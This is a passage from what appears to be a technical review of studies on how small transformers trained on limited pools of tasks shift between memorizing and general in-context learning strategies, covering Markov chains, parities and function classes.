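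The order of the examples can also encourage composition. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained eight-layer transformers on the function b^(a^x) mod P, mostly with P = 59. The hidden numbers a and b were primitive roots of P, meaning their powers give every nonzero remainder mod P. The models were trained on 80% of the pairs (a, b) and tested on the rest, but every value of a and b appeared in training.

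In the curriculum version, each sequence contained examples of a^x, then examples of b^x, and finally examples of the full function. The comparison model trained on sequences of 24 examples of the full function, and on the single exponentials in separate sequences. Both models did well on unseen pairs, but the curriculum models made fewer errors. They could also often solve the full function before any example of it appeared in the context, which the comparison model could not do.

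To solve it, the model has to work out a from the first set of examples and then use a to compute a different function, because feeding the answer from one part into the other gives the wrong result. Suppose a = 2, b = 8 and x = 6. Since 2⁶ = 64, the first part of the curriculum gives 5, the remainder after division by 59. But powers of 8 mod 59 repeat every 58 steps, so the exponent should be the remainder of 64 after division by 58, which is 6. The correct answer is 8⁶ mod 59 = 7, whereas using 5 as the exponent would give 23.

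Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers (probes) to read this exponent and the value of b from the model's internal vectors. In a curriculum model with 10, 10 and 4 examples of the three kinds, the probes worked well while the model was solving the full function, and best in the middle layers. They worked much worse in the comparison model. Probes can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the researchers call their evidence about the mechanism correlational.

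One test by Lee and colleagues does show that the models rely on the first two sets of examples. The test followed examples for one pair (a, b) with examples of the full function for a different pair. The 10-10-4 and 8-8-8 models failed completely, and more examples of the full function did not help. A model trained with 4, 4 and 16 examples improved slightly as it saw more full-function examples, so it had also learned to infer the full function directly.

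The two kinds of model also learned in different orders. The 10-10-4 model mastered the full function only after the single exponentials. The 4-4-16 model first learned to solve the full function from many examples, then could solve it without examples soon after learning the single exponentials. All these models trained on the same share of pairs, so the number of tasks can't explain why they relied on composition to different degrees.

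## Four competing strategies for a fixed set of Markov chains (2024–2025)

Park and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains, which a network can memorize, unlike the endless supply of chains that Edelman and colleagues used. The networks had two layers and used vectors of 64 numbers, and a full run took about 108,000 steps of 128 sequences each. The researchers also drew each chain's share of the training data at random, so some chains appeared more often than others, but the exact shares made little difference.

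### How the four strategies predict

A model can count single states or transitions, and it can use the counts either to recognize a stored chain or to predict the next state directly. These choices give the four predictors that Park and colleagues compared with their networks. Let Tₘ(i, j) be the probability that stored chain m moves from state i to state j, πₘ(i) the long-run share of time it spends in state i, and wₘ its share of the training data.

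The two memorizing strategies differ in how they score a stored chain against the context x₁, …, xₜ:

Unigram score: Uₘ = πₘ(x₁) · πₘ(x₂) · … · πₘ(xₜ)

Bigram score: Bₘ = Tₘ(x₁, x₂) · Tₘ(x₂, x₃) · … · Tₘ(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Both then average the stored chains' predictions, weighted by these scores. With Uₘ or Bₘ in place of "score", the probability that the next state is j is

P(j) = Σₘ wₘ · scoreₘ · Tₘ(xₜ, j) / Σₘ wₘ · scoreₘ

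The two general strategies use only the counts. If state j has occurred nⱼ times in t positions, unigram counting predicts it with probability nⱼ/t. Bigram counting uses the add-one estimate.

Unigram memorizing ignores the order of the states when it identifies the chain, but it predicts with the stored transition probabilities from the current state, so on training chains it can do much better than unigram counting. It fails when the stored chains have similar long-run frequencies. In the earlier two-state example, one stored chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, but both spend half their time in each state. Their unigram scores are therefore always equal, and the predicted probability of staying is always 0.55.

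For the unseen chain in that example, which stays in its current state with probability 0.4, this vague answer is better than the confident one from bigram memorizing. Its KL divergence from the true chain is 0.045 nats, compared with 0.105 for bigram memorizing.

### Shuffled contexts and fresh matrices

Park and colleagues tested whether a network uses transitions by shuffling the states in its context, which destroys their order but preserves how often each state appears. They divided the resulting increase in the network's error by the error of a predictor that knows only the true long-run frequencies. A result near 0 suggests a unigram strategy, and a result near 1 suggests a bigram strategy.

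A second test detects recall of the training chains. The researchers took a context from a chain outside the training set and used the network's predictions to fill in a complete transition matrix. They then compared this matrix with the M training matrices and with M freshly drawn ones:

recall score = 1 − (KL to the nearest training matrix) / (KL to the nearest fresh matrix)

If the distances are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.75. A network that only counts has no reason to land nearer to one set than to the other, so its score should be close to 0. The context has to come from a chain outside both sets, since even pure counting ends up near a training matrix when that matrix generated the context. (The main text describes the test this way, but the appendix describes an average over sequences from the training chains.)

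| Strategy | Effect of shuffling | Closer to training matrices? |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram memorizing | Small | Yes |
| Bigram memorizing | Large | Yes |
| Unigram counting | Small | No |
| Bigram counting | Large | No |

The third method fits a weighted mix of the four predictors to the network's output. Park and colleagues chose non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimized the squared difference between the mix and the network's probabilities. They fit the weights only on contexts from training chains. The strategy with the largest weight generally agreed with the results of the other two tests.

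### A threshold at 64 chains, and what happens later

After 839 training steps, the error on unseen chains fell slowly as M increased, then dropped abruptly at 64 chains. Above 64 chains, the network did almost equally well on seen and unseen chains. Its error on the training chains rose slightly with M.

Park and colleagues chose step 839 because it shows the threshold clearly, but the number of chains required depends on when they test the network. With 128 chains, the error on both seen and unseen chains dropped near step 600, when the network began to count transitions with a statistical induction head. The error on training chains then continued to fall slowly while the error on unseen chains rose again. The weighted mix identifies the strategies behind this transient generalization:

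| M | Early in training | Later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unigram counting | Unigram memorizing | Bigram memorizing |
| 64 | Unigram counting | Bigram counting | Bigram memorizing |
| 2,048 | Unigram counting | Bigram counting | Bigram counting |

The networks that returned to memorizing were mostly those trained on 32 to 1,024 chains. A threshold measured at the end of training would therefore be much higher than 64. The network trained on 2,048 chains had not noticeably returned to memorizing when its training ended, but it might have done so with more training.

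The researchers demonstrated the change by giving the network a context that repeated the states 0, 1, 2 over and over, which a random chain would be extremely unlikely to produce. While the network mainly used bigram counting, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. Once it mainly used bigram memorizing, it generated a different sequence that fitted a stored chain, and accuracy fell to one third.

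Park and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training loss. Bigram counting appears earlier, but bigram memorizing predicts the training chains better, so gradient descent keeps shifting weight towards it. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop abstract on the same kind of data, extends this explanation to any general solution, which can be transient if gradient descent can reach a narrower solution that fits the training distribution better. It also suggests that the narrower solution arrives later when it needs a more complex circuit.

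The loss on training chains can hide shifts between strategies. In a run with 128 chains and learned position vectors, this loss changed smoothly while the fitted weights moved from one strategy to another, but the error on unseen chains changed suddenly when bigram counting appeared.

### What a good fit shows

The weighted mix matched the networks' outputs closely, with a squared error of around 0.001 in most settings and about 0.005 where one strategy was replacing another. If the error is summed over the ten states, 0.005 isn't negligible, because the predictions of ideal bigram counting and ideal bigram memorizing differ by only about 0.016 on the same scale after 400 states of a training chain. The fit is therefore least reliable where two strategies seem to be competing.

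Two controls make it less likely that the changes in strategy are an artefact of the fit. When Park and colleagues replaced the four strategies with four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always predicts state 0, the weights stayed largely constant during training. When they fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight.

The best evidence is that weights fitted only on training chains predicted how the error rose and fell on unseen chains. The networks always did slightly better on unseen chains than this fixed mix predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that the memorizing circuit may respond more strongly to contexts from training chains.

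None of this evidence shows how the network computes its predictions, because different circuits with the same outputs would fit equally well. For example, D'Angelo and colleagues showed that a single induction head can mix unigram and bigram counting.

Park and colleagues therefore also examined the networks' attention patterns. In a model trained on 64 chains with one attention head per layer, attention was mostly uniform at step 189, when unigram counting dominated. At step 855, it had the pattern of a statistical induction head. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous and current states, and the second layer was nearly uniform again. This would allow the first layer to encode each transition and the second to combine them, as a bigram memorizing strategy requires.

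They also searched for stored chains in the second feedforward layer, which has 256 hidden units. Each unit's output weights, passed through the final readout, give a probability distribution over the next state. For each of 100 randomly chosen rows of the transition matrices, the researchers picked the unit whose distribution came closest:

| Network | KL for training rows | KL for unseen rows |
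|---|---|---|
| M = 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| M = 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| M = 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained network scored 0.34. Only the network with four chains shows a clear difference between training and unseen rows. The small gap at 64 chains doesn't rule out memorization, because 64 chains have 640 rows and the layer could not devote one unit to each row. The researchers did need to combine more units to reconstruct a row when M was larger. They describe the attention evidence as consistent with their account and say causal experiments could help confirm it.

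Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, ran causal experiments on six-layer networks with six-state chains. They first trained a network on three chains and computed a task vector for each, an internal summary of which chain the context comes from. Each task vector is the average of the network's internal vectors over contexts from that chain, minus the overall average. They then replaced the network's combination of the three task vectors with a random one. If the combination encodes the weights on the stored chains, the predictions should move to the average of the three chains' predictions under the new weights. The KL divergence from that target fell from 0.23 to 0.06, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

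Yan and colleagues also trained networks on three common chains and many rare ones. Removing the task-vector directions for the common chains destroyed the networks' ability to use context on those chains, but eliminated only 13% of the benefit of context on unseen chains. Removing a different set of directions eliminated nearly all of the benefit on unseen chains and only 2% on the common ones. A single network can therefore contain both strategies in largely separate directions, as Park and colleagues' account of competition would require. Because Park and colleagues trained different networks, the result doesn't confirm the mix of strategies at any particular point in their runs.

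### Why recognition needs less context than estimation

*A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* (ICML 2026) analyses recognition and estimation for Markov chains, as Cagnetta and Christensen did for topics. When M is small, the ideal predictor selects the stored chain that best fits the context, and its error falls exponentially with context length. When M is large, the ideal predictor approaches one based on transition counts. Its error also falls with more context, but the abstract doesn't give a rate for this case.

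The exponential rate follows from Bayes' rule. Each transition from the true chain multiplies its odds against a wrong chain by some factor, on average greater than one. After L states, the weight left on M − 1 wrong chains is roughly

(M − 1) · e^(−DL)

where D is the average evidence per transition, measured in nats. For two unrelated ten-state chains with flat Dirichlet rows, D is about 0.90. Twenty transitions then give about 18 nats of evidence, or odds of roughly 65 million to one against a typical wrong chain. The closest wrong chain takes longer to rule out, but increasing M from 64 to 2,048 adds only log 32 ≈ 3.5 nats to the evidence needed, which is about four more transitions.

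Estimation is slower because the context has to supply all the probabilities. A ten-state chain has 90 free numbers, and each row receives only about a tenth of the transitions. The expected error of the add-one estimate is approximately

(S − 1) / (2(L/S + S))

which for long contexts is close to S(S − 1)/(2L). More exact calculation gives an error of about 0.2 nats after 100 states and 0.08 after 400. By then, the error from recognizing a stored chain is practically zero.

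*Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) gives a guarantee for the hardest chains. With more than two states, the best achievable worst-case error is of order

(S²/L) · log(L/S²)

The logarithm makes this rate slower than the average rate for random chains. For two states, the corresponding rate is log log L / L. Apart from slowly growing factors, all these estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/L, so doubling the context roughly halves them.

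### When more context makes predictions worse

As in the two-chain example, a longer context can make a memorizing strategy worse on unseen chains, because the strategy converges on the closest stored chain. With ten states, that chain is usually a poor match. Park and colleagues found that a new chain was typically further from the closest stored chain than from the average of all the chains.

A calculation for a single row shows why the average does well. In the direction of KL divergence that Park and colleagues use, two unrelated rows differ by 0.90 nats on average, while uniform probabilities differ from a random row by only 0.53 nats. A large training set includes chains that are closer than 0.90, but a good match has to be close in all ten rows.

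Different strategies can also dominate at different context lengths. In a network trained on 16 chains for about 26,000 steps, the error on unseen chains first rose as the context grew, then fell. According to Park and colleagues, such networks use bigram memorizing on short contexts and shift towards unigram counting on long ones. The error rises at first because the network mistakes the unseen chain for one it was trained on.

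Shuffling the context can produce the reverse pattern. In some networks, the error first fell as the shuffled context grew, because state frequencies were enough to identify a roughly suitable stored chain. With more context, the networks switched to bigram counting and estimated the wrong transitions from the shuffled sequence, and the error stopped falling and even rose slightly.

The results depend heavily on the number of states. With two states, Park and colleagues almost never saw bigram counting win, even with 2,048 chains. They conclude that small matrices are easy to memorize. But a two-state chain has only two free parameters, so with 2,048 random chains stored, a new chain is typically about 0.01 away from the nearest one. This makes the two bigram strategies hard to tell apart.

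### Wider networks and other designs

When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide, the number of chains needed to observe bigram counting rose from 64 to 1,024. They held the amount of computation constant, so the wider network trained for only about a sixteenth as many steps, but it still memorized more.

With equal computation, smaller networks developed bigram counting more reliably. The result reverses if each network gets the same number of steps. After 10,000 steps, wider networks seemed better at handling unseen chains, as other researchers had found earlier. Park and colleagues attribute this to large networks learning faster.

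They also varied other parts of the design:

- **Feedforward layers:** The hidden part of these layers is normally four times as wide as the vectors. With a ratio of 0.25, bigram counting appeared with only 32 chains. With a ratio of 16, it never appeared with 64. This supports the idea that feedforward layers store the training chains.
- **Position vectors:** The main model used rotary encoding. Learned position vectors favoured unigram memorizing and raised the observed threshold to 256 chains.
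- **Attention heads:** Using one head or 16 per layer made little difference.
- **Transition tokens:** When each token encoded the last transition as well as the current state, unigram memorizing disappeared. The network could count transitions without first building a circuit to detect them, so bigram memorizing was both easy to learn and better on the training data.

Giving the network the transitions directly doesn't change the chains or the number of chains, M, so a threshold in M also depends on how easily the network can build each circuit.

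### Thirty states and three outcomes

Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, varied the number of tasks and the network width over a larger range. They trained two-layer networks with widths from 8 to 512 on 1 to 10,000 chains of 30 states each. Each run took 10,000 steps with 500 sequences of 1,000 states. They then tested the networks on 10,000 unseen chains and measured the loss near the end of the context.

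The researchers used sparse chains with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which gives each state only about four likely successors on average. A context of 1,000 states therefore contains more useful evidence than it would for flat random rows.

The networks showed three regimes. With few chains, they had a low training loss and a rising loss on unseen chains, especially when they were wide, and their attention was uniform over the context. With many chains and a width of up to 32, neither loss improved much, so the networks had neither memorized the chains nor learned to estimate new ones. With many chains and greater width, they switched suddenly from memorizing to estimating, and the attention pattern of an induction head appeared.

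Lepage and colleagues point out that 32, the width at which networks stopped failing, is close to the number of states. A network needs enough width to distinguish 30 states while it copies and compares them. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that extra width favours memorizing, because width helps bigram counting only until the network can represent the circuit, and any further width provides more room to store chains.

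However, the two experiments measure different things, because Lepage and colleagues trained models of every width for the same number of steps, while Park and colleagues trained them with the same amount of computation. Lepage and colleagues inferred the strategies from losses and attention patterns, without separately testing recall.

### One chain with 30 factorial labellings

Lepage and colleagues also trained networks on a single chain, which the networks quickly memorized, failing on other chains. When the 30 states were relabelled at random for every training sequence, the same networks did about as well on unseen chains as networks trained on a new chain for every sequence.

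For example, suppose that in one chain A usually leads to B, B to C, and C to A. Swapping the labels A and B gives a chain in which B usually leads to A, A to C, and C to B. A stored rule that B follows A works for the original sequence but fails for the relabelled one. Counting transitions works for both because the labels only need to stay the same within each sequence.

The states of a three-state chain can be labelled in only six ways, so a network could store all six versions of the chain. With 30 states, there are 30! possible labellings (about 2.7 × 10³²), and training used only 5 million sequences, so practically every sequence had a transition matrix that the network had never seen.

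Because all these matrices come from one chain, an ideal predictor could still store that chain and use the context to work out the labels. Identifying one of the 30! possible labellings takes about 75 nats of information, and each transition can supply at most about 1.7 on average, so the predictor would need at least 43 transitions, far fewer than a context of 1,000 states contains. But a small transformer would have to search an enormous number of labellings, while counting requires only two attention layers. The networks' success on unrelated chains suggests that they learned to count.

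In this experiment, M is 30! if different labellings of the same chain count as different tasks, and 1 if they don't. They are different tasks for a network that stores transitions by label. Todd and colleagues' experiment with 11 algebraic groups had a similar ambiguity, because they reassigned the letters in every sequence.

The relabelled matrices all contain the same probabilities in different arrangements, so relabelling one chain isn't equivalent in every respect to having an unlimited supply of chains. It probably helps that a 30-state chain has 30 rows, each drawn independently from the distribution that also produced the test chains. A two-state chain would have only two rows and two labellings.

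Lepage and colleagues then removed fixed labels by giving each state a random vector that changed from sequence to sequence. This required a larger network, with four layers. After training on chains with 30 states, the network could predict chains with more than twice as many, though slightly less well than direct counting. A network with learned state vectors cannot handle additional states because it has no vectors for them, and it also did worse on chains with fewer states. The random vectors also made predictions more robust on less sparse chains, but slightly worse on chains like those in training.

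Adding chains or labellings also reduces how often each one appears. At step 839, Park and colleagues' networks had seen about 107,000 sequences, an average of 1,700 per chain when M was 64 and 52 when M was 2,048. Yan and colleagues separated the effect of the number of chains from that of the data per chain in their experiment with common and rare chains. When the rare chains together made up a tenth of the training data, each received less data as their number grew, and the networks shifted from memorizing to the general strategy. When the researchers instead kept the data per rare chain fixed, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Wider networks and longer training only delayed the shift. Yan and colleagues conclude that their networks shifted because they had too little data per chain, not because they lacked room to store more chains.

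## Learning function classes from a limited pool of functions (2025–2026)

To measure how many functions a transformer must train on to generalize, researchers need to train it on a fixed pool of M functions and test it on functions outside the pool, as Park and colleagues did with Markov chains. Few have done this for function classes. The most detailed results are for parities, which Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers could not learn even when trained on all 45 functions in the family.

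### Parities with written steps

A k-parity on d bits outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits at k secret positions are 1. With d = 20 and k = 3, there are 1,140 such functions. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate results before the answer (chain of thought). These results are the bit at the first secret position, then the parity of the bits at the first two, and so on up to all k. The examples in the context include them too.

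Here are three examples of a 3-parity on six bits whose secret positions are 1, 3 and 4:

| Input | Written steps | Secret bits |
|---|---|---|
| 101100 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 011001 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 110010 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

A step differs from the one before it exactly when the new secret bit is 1, so the steps reveal every secret bit. The last secret bit is 1, 0 and 0 in the three examples, and only position 4 has those values. The final answers alone (1, 1 and 1) fit four of the 20 possible sets of positions.

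The steps also remove the obstacle that makes ordinary parities hard to learn, because the model can find the positions one at a time and each one it finds lowers the loss.

### Why about D tasks can be enough for Dᵀ

Abedsoltan and colleagues treat parities as one case of a larger family, in which every task consists of T steps, each using one of D possible operations, so there are Dᵀ tasks. For parities, T is k and D is d, because each step adds the bit at one of d positions. For d = 20 and k = 3, Dᵀ is 8,000 rather than 1,140, because it includes repeated positions and counts different orders separately. Without written steps, these parities have a single step with 1,140 choices.

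The argument is that a learner needs to have seen every choice at every step, but not every combination of choices. Suppose the training tasks are a random sample in which all D choices are equally likely at each step. The probability that a particular choice never appears at a particular step in M tasks is

(1 − 1/D)ᴹ ≤ e^(−M/D)

There are DT pairs of a choice and a step, so the probability that any of them is missing is at most DT · e^(−M/D). This falls to 1% when

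M = D · ln(100DT)

For d = 20 and k = 3, that is about 174 tasks. For d = 15, raising k from 3 to 7 increases the number of tasks only from 126 to 139, while the number of parities grows from 455 to 6,435.

The learner then identifies a new task one step at a time by comparing the examples with its stored choices. Any two positions hold different bits in half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong positions. With 20 positions, ten examples leave an average of about 0.02 wrong positions per step.

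This learner uses a general strategy for whole tasks but memorizes the choices that make them up, so it can solve a new combination of choices it saw in training but can't handle a choice that was missing from training.

The theorem shows that some learner succeeds when given the division into steps and unlimited data for each training task, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will turn a transformer into such a learner. It is also no use for small families. With d = 10 and k = 2, for example, the formula requires 76 tasks, but only 45 exist.

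### How many parities the transformers needed

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this on three-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, using 40 examples in the context. They held out some parities and some input strings, so the final test paired unseen parities with unseen inputs. The training set contained 20,000 sequences (50,000 for d = 20), divided equally among the training parities.

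With d = 15, training on about 122 parities gave more than 95% accuracy on unseen ones for every k from 3 to 7. That is 27% of the family when k is 3, but only 1.9% when k is 7. A model that recalled a stored parity would be right only half the time on an unseen one, because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs.

The researchers also compared d = 10, 15 and 20 with k fixed at 3. The models performed similarly when the number of training parities grew in proportion to d · ln d. The largest pool for d = 20 had about 240 parities. From d = 10 to d = 20, the total number of parities rises 9.5-fold but d · ln d rises only 2.6-fold, so the models did not need a fixed share of the family. Three values of d are too few to distinguish d · ln d growth from linear growth.

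Without written steps, the models did only slightly better than chance on unseen 2-parities of ten bits, however many of the others they trained on. They also struggled with new inputs for the parities they had trained on, and did worse as the number of parities grew. The 40 examples in the context would normally rule out every wrong parity, so the models had enough information but lacked a way to find the right one.

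The researchers trained linear probes on the last attention layer to see whether the models identify the secret positions. The probes recovered the current secret position at each step with 91% to 100% accuracy, though this does not prove that the models use that information.

Abedsoltan and colleagues found similar scaling for arithmetic expressions in which each step either adds or multiplies the next bit. A few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of more than 33 million tasks. In a third family, the model translated a word through a chain of languages. The number of training tasks it needed grew linearly with the length of the chain, faster than the logarithmic growth in the theorem. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate from step to step.

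### Choosing the wrong parities

A model trained on a large pool of tasks can still fail on new ones if the pool leaves out one of the choices at a given step. With d = 10 and k = 3, there are 120 parities. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the 20 whose second secret position is 5 and trained on the rest. Accuracy on the removed parities was 45.6%, which is chance level. Position 5 had appeared in training as the first secret position in ten parities and as the last in six, but this did not help the model use it at the second step.

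In another run, they removed all eight parities that contain both position 4 and position 6, and accuracy on those parities was 96.2%. Each position had still appeared at the steps where the removed parities use it, so only the combination was new. Both results match the coverage argument's prediction and suggest that the models store a separate set of positions for each step.

Random pools have small gaps of the same kind. The paper's examples list the secret positions in ascending order, so with 20 bits, position 18 can come first in only one 3-parity, the one with positions 18, 19 and 20. If a pool contains 174 random parities, about 2% of the unseen parities will use a position at a step where it never appeared in training, so a model can fail completely on a few tasks and still have a high average accuracy.

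### The spread of the training functions

Coverage has no exact equivalent for functions with continuous weights, because every new function differs a little from all the training ones. Goddard and colleagues drew their training functions from a cap on a sphere and measured the spread by the angle from the cap's centre to its edge, which is 180° when the cap covers the whole sphere.

Goddard and colleagues first drew a new linear function for every sequence, so the only limit on the training functions was how far their weight vectors could spread from a central one. When that spread was below about 120°, the models did well only on the part of the sphere they had trained on. Above it, they did about equally well everywhere, including on weight vectors opposite the central one. Noise in the outputs moved the transition to about 135°. Changing the number of dimensions or layers did not move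 the 120° transition, whereas Raventós and colleagues' threshold for linear regression with a limited pool rose with the number of dimensions. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the transition seems to depend on the angle rather than on the share of functions that training covers.

An ideal Bayesian predictor for these training data would never generalize this way, because its prior gives no weight to vectors outside the cap and its estimate can move no farther than the cap's edge. The transformers did better on distant functions because they had not learned that predictor.

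Goddard and colleagues' phase diagram, which varies both the angle and the number of functions, has the three regions described earlier: failure even inside the cap, success only inside it, and success on the opposite side of the sphere as well. Success means an error below 1% of the largest possible error. The third region's boundary is diagonal, so the number of functions needed to reach it depends on their spread. Models trained on a few functions from a wide cap also did badly near its centre, which suggests that density matters too, since a wider cap spreads the same number of functions more thinly.

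The phase diagram covers only linear functions. For nonlinear regression, Goddard and colleagues used small ReLU networks with three inputs, three hidden units and 12 weights. They varied only the spread, so there is no measured threshold in M for these functions. When they drew all 12 weights from one sphere, the transition came at about 60°, and test functions near the centre or directly opposite it had lower errors than those halfway between. When they drew each layer's weights from a separate sphere, the transition came at about 135°.

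The difference between 60° and 135° also shows how much the measure depends on the way the weights are drawn. In a ReLU network, swapping two hidden units changes the weight vector but not the function, so two weight vectors can be far apart on the sphere and still define the same task. Goddard and colleagues note that it is unclear how to measure task similarity outside the linear case.

### Single-index functions with 24 to 192 tasks

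Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, did vary the number of nonlinear functions. A single-index function computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curve. In their experiments, all functions shared the curve

g(u) = (√3/2) · u + (√2/4) · (u² − 1), where u = a · x / √d

and differed only in the direction a. On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

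The two models compared each have a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax, and neither is a full transformer. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs, then passes the result through a learned curve. The kernel learner first expands the inputs into a fixed list of linear and quadratic features, then applies attention to those.

With 24 inputs, Gu and colleagues trained both models on pools of 24, 48, 96, 144 and 192 functions. They kept the total number of prompts at 1.2 million, and each context had 768 examples. As the pool grew, the gap between the errors on seen and unseen functions narrowed. The feature learner's gap narrowed mainly because its error on unseen functions fell. The kernel learner's error on unseen functions also fell, but its error on seen functions rose. The researchers report no sharp threshold.

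Because the total was fixed, the number of prompts per function fell from 50,000 to 6,250 as the pool grew. In Yan and colleagues' Markov chain experiment, it was this kind of reduction, rather than the number of chains, that moved networks to the general strategy. Here the number of functions matters in its own right, as a run with a fixed pool of 24 functions and 32 inputs shows. The limits for unlimited training data come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not a rigorous proof but matched the experiments closely:

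| Model and training data | Error on seen functions | Error on unseen functions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learner, 1.2 million prompts | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Feature learner, unlimited prompts | 0.035 | 0.357 |
| Kernel learner, 1.2 million prompts | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Kernel learner, unlimited prompts | 0.023 | 0.671 |

More prompts from the same 24 functions would therefore not help with new functions. According to the theory, attention learns to pass on the directions that occur in the pool and suppress the others. In 32 dimensions, 24 vectors leave eight dimensions uncovered, so on average the model cannot detect a quarter of a new direction's squared length. The kernel learner has 559 features, and 24 functions cover at most 24 dimensions of that space, which helps to explain its larger error.

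This also suggests why there is no sudden change. Each new function in the pool fills slightly more of the space, and linear attention cannot represent the exact memorizing predictor, so the model has no complete memorizing strategy to switch from.

### Mixing several classes

Diversity can also mean training on several function classes at once. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, studied the long period at the start of training when the loss barely moves. They trained transformers on combinations of up to six classes with ten inputs, drawing functions from each whole class rather than from a limited pool. The table gives the average number of training steps before a class left the plateau, for four of the six:

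| Classes trained together | Linear | Sparse linear | 2-parity | 3-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 33,800 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 17,500 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,300 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

The batch size stayed the same, so with six classes, each class supplied only a sixth of each batch. The model therefore left the plateau on sparse linear functions after about a hundredth as many sparse prompts as it needed when trained on them alone.

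The parity results are more surprising, because these parities had no written steps. A network that learned nothing from a million training steps on parities alone learned them within a few thousand steps when it also trained on other classes. But ten bits allow only 45 parities of two bits and 120 of three, so all of them could have appeared in training. The network may have memorized them and used the context to choose among them, so the experiment does not show that mixing classes leads to a method for unseen parities.

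During the plateau, the models had already learned to recognize the class, and they gave the best answer possible without knowing which function from the class produced the examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models are slow to leave the plateau because they must first learn something they need for using the examples in every class. To test this, they trained a model on one class until it left the plateau, then switched it to another, and the second plateau was shorter. Training first on a lookup task that requires an induction head did not shorten the plateau much, so the shared part must be something else, which they could not identify.

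Mixing in other classes shortened the plateau for every class except sequences generated by random automata. Adding those sequences still shortened the plateaus of the other classes.

### Shared directions as an explanation

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derived a shorter plateau in a one-layer linear attention model, which is simple enough to analyse. The model learns linear functions from two classes. Each class uses weight vectors from its own subspace, and the two subspaces share some directions. They compare this mixture with a single class that covers all the directions in both subspaces.

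The shared directions occur in both classes, so their signal is twice as strong as that of the others, and the model learns them first. This increases a scale factor that multiplies the output for every direction, and the remaining directions then grow quickly. The model therefore spends most of the plateau learning the shared part, as Kim and colleagues had guessed. If κ is the fraction of each class's directions that the other class shares, then for small initial weights the main part of the plateau shortens by a factor of about

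(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

The factor is 1 when the classes share nothing or everything. Its lowest value is 0.83, when κ is about 0.17. The derivation also relies on an assumption about how the shared and separate directions grow relative to each other.

The 17% reduction is small compared with the one Kim and colleagues found, where adding just one other class roughly halved the average plateau for sparse linear functions. The comparisons differ, because Kim and colleagues compared each mixture with its separate classes, but shared directions still probably account for only part of the effect. Kwon and colleagues did see the predicted order in a standard transformer trained on linear and sparse linear functions, with the error falling first on sparse functions and soon after on ordinary linear functions.

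The same analysis predicts which unseen functions a model can learn. With enough examples in the context, linear attention trained on several subspaces can learn any weight vector in their span, meaning any sum of vectors from them. Outside the span, the error grows with the vector's angle from it. Transformers behaved the same way, including on nonlinear functions. After training on multiples of each of three cosine waves, a transformer also did well on sums of the three. Yadlowsky and colleagues' models, by contrast, failed on sums of lines and sine waves. The results may differ because Kwon and colleagues used waves of fixed frequency, which leaves only three unknown numbers, and the output depends linearly on them.

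The span cannot explain the 120° transition that Goddard and colleagues found. Even a narrow cap contains weight vectors that span the whole space, so by this rule a model trained on one should handle every linear function, but transformers trained on narrow caps did not. Spanning the space may be necessary for generalization, but it is not always enough.

### Sparse linear functions and decision trees

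Garg and colleagues tested a limited pool of functions in the appendix to their 2022 paper, but only for ordinary linear functions with 20 weights. Training on 10,000 distinct weight vectors gave nearly the same error on new functions as training on 32 million. A model that always chose the best of the 10,000 stored vectors would have an error of about 0.5. The transformer's error was far lower, so it had learned a general method.

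The figure of 10,000 is below the threshold of at least 16,384 that Raventós and colleagues found with only eight weights, but the two numbers measure different things. Garg and colleagues looked for low error on new functions, while Raventós and colleagues tested whether more training data moved the model towards the general predictor or away from it. Garg and colleagues did not report the pool size at which their model stopped memorizing.

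Nobody appears to have measured a threshold in M for sparse linear functions or decision trees. Kim and colleagues trained on sparse linear functions but put no limit on the weights. Panwar and colleagues came closest. They trained on between 10 and 5,000 fixed sets of products but drew new weights for each prompt, so their pool limited which terms could occur together, but not the number of functions.

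A true limited pool would separate these two kinds of variety. With 20 inputs and three nonzero weights, 10,000 random functions would give about nine weight vectors for each of the 1,140 possible supports. A network could then have seen every support in training and still need a general method to find the weights.

Decision trees would suit such a test even better. Two random trees have independent leaf values, so a stored tree barely helps predict a new one. High accuracy on unseen trees would therefore be good evidence of a general strategy, even with a very large training pool.

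## The circuits behind the strategies and two thresholds in the number of chains (2026)

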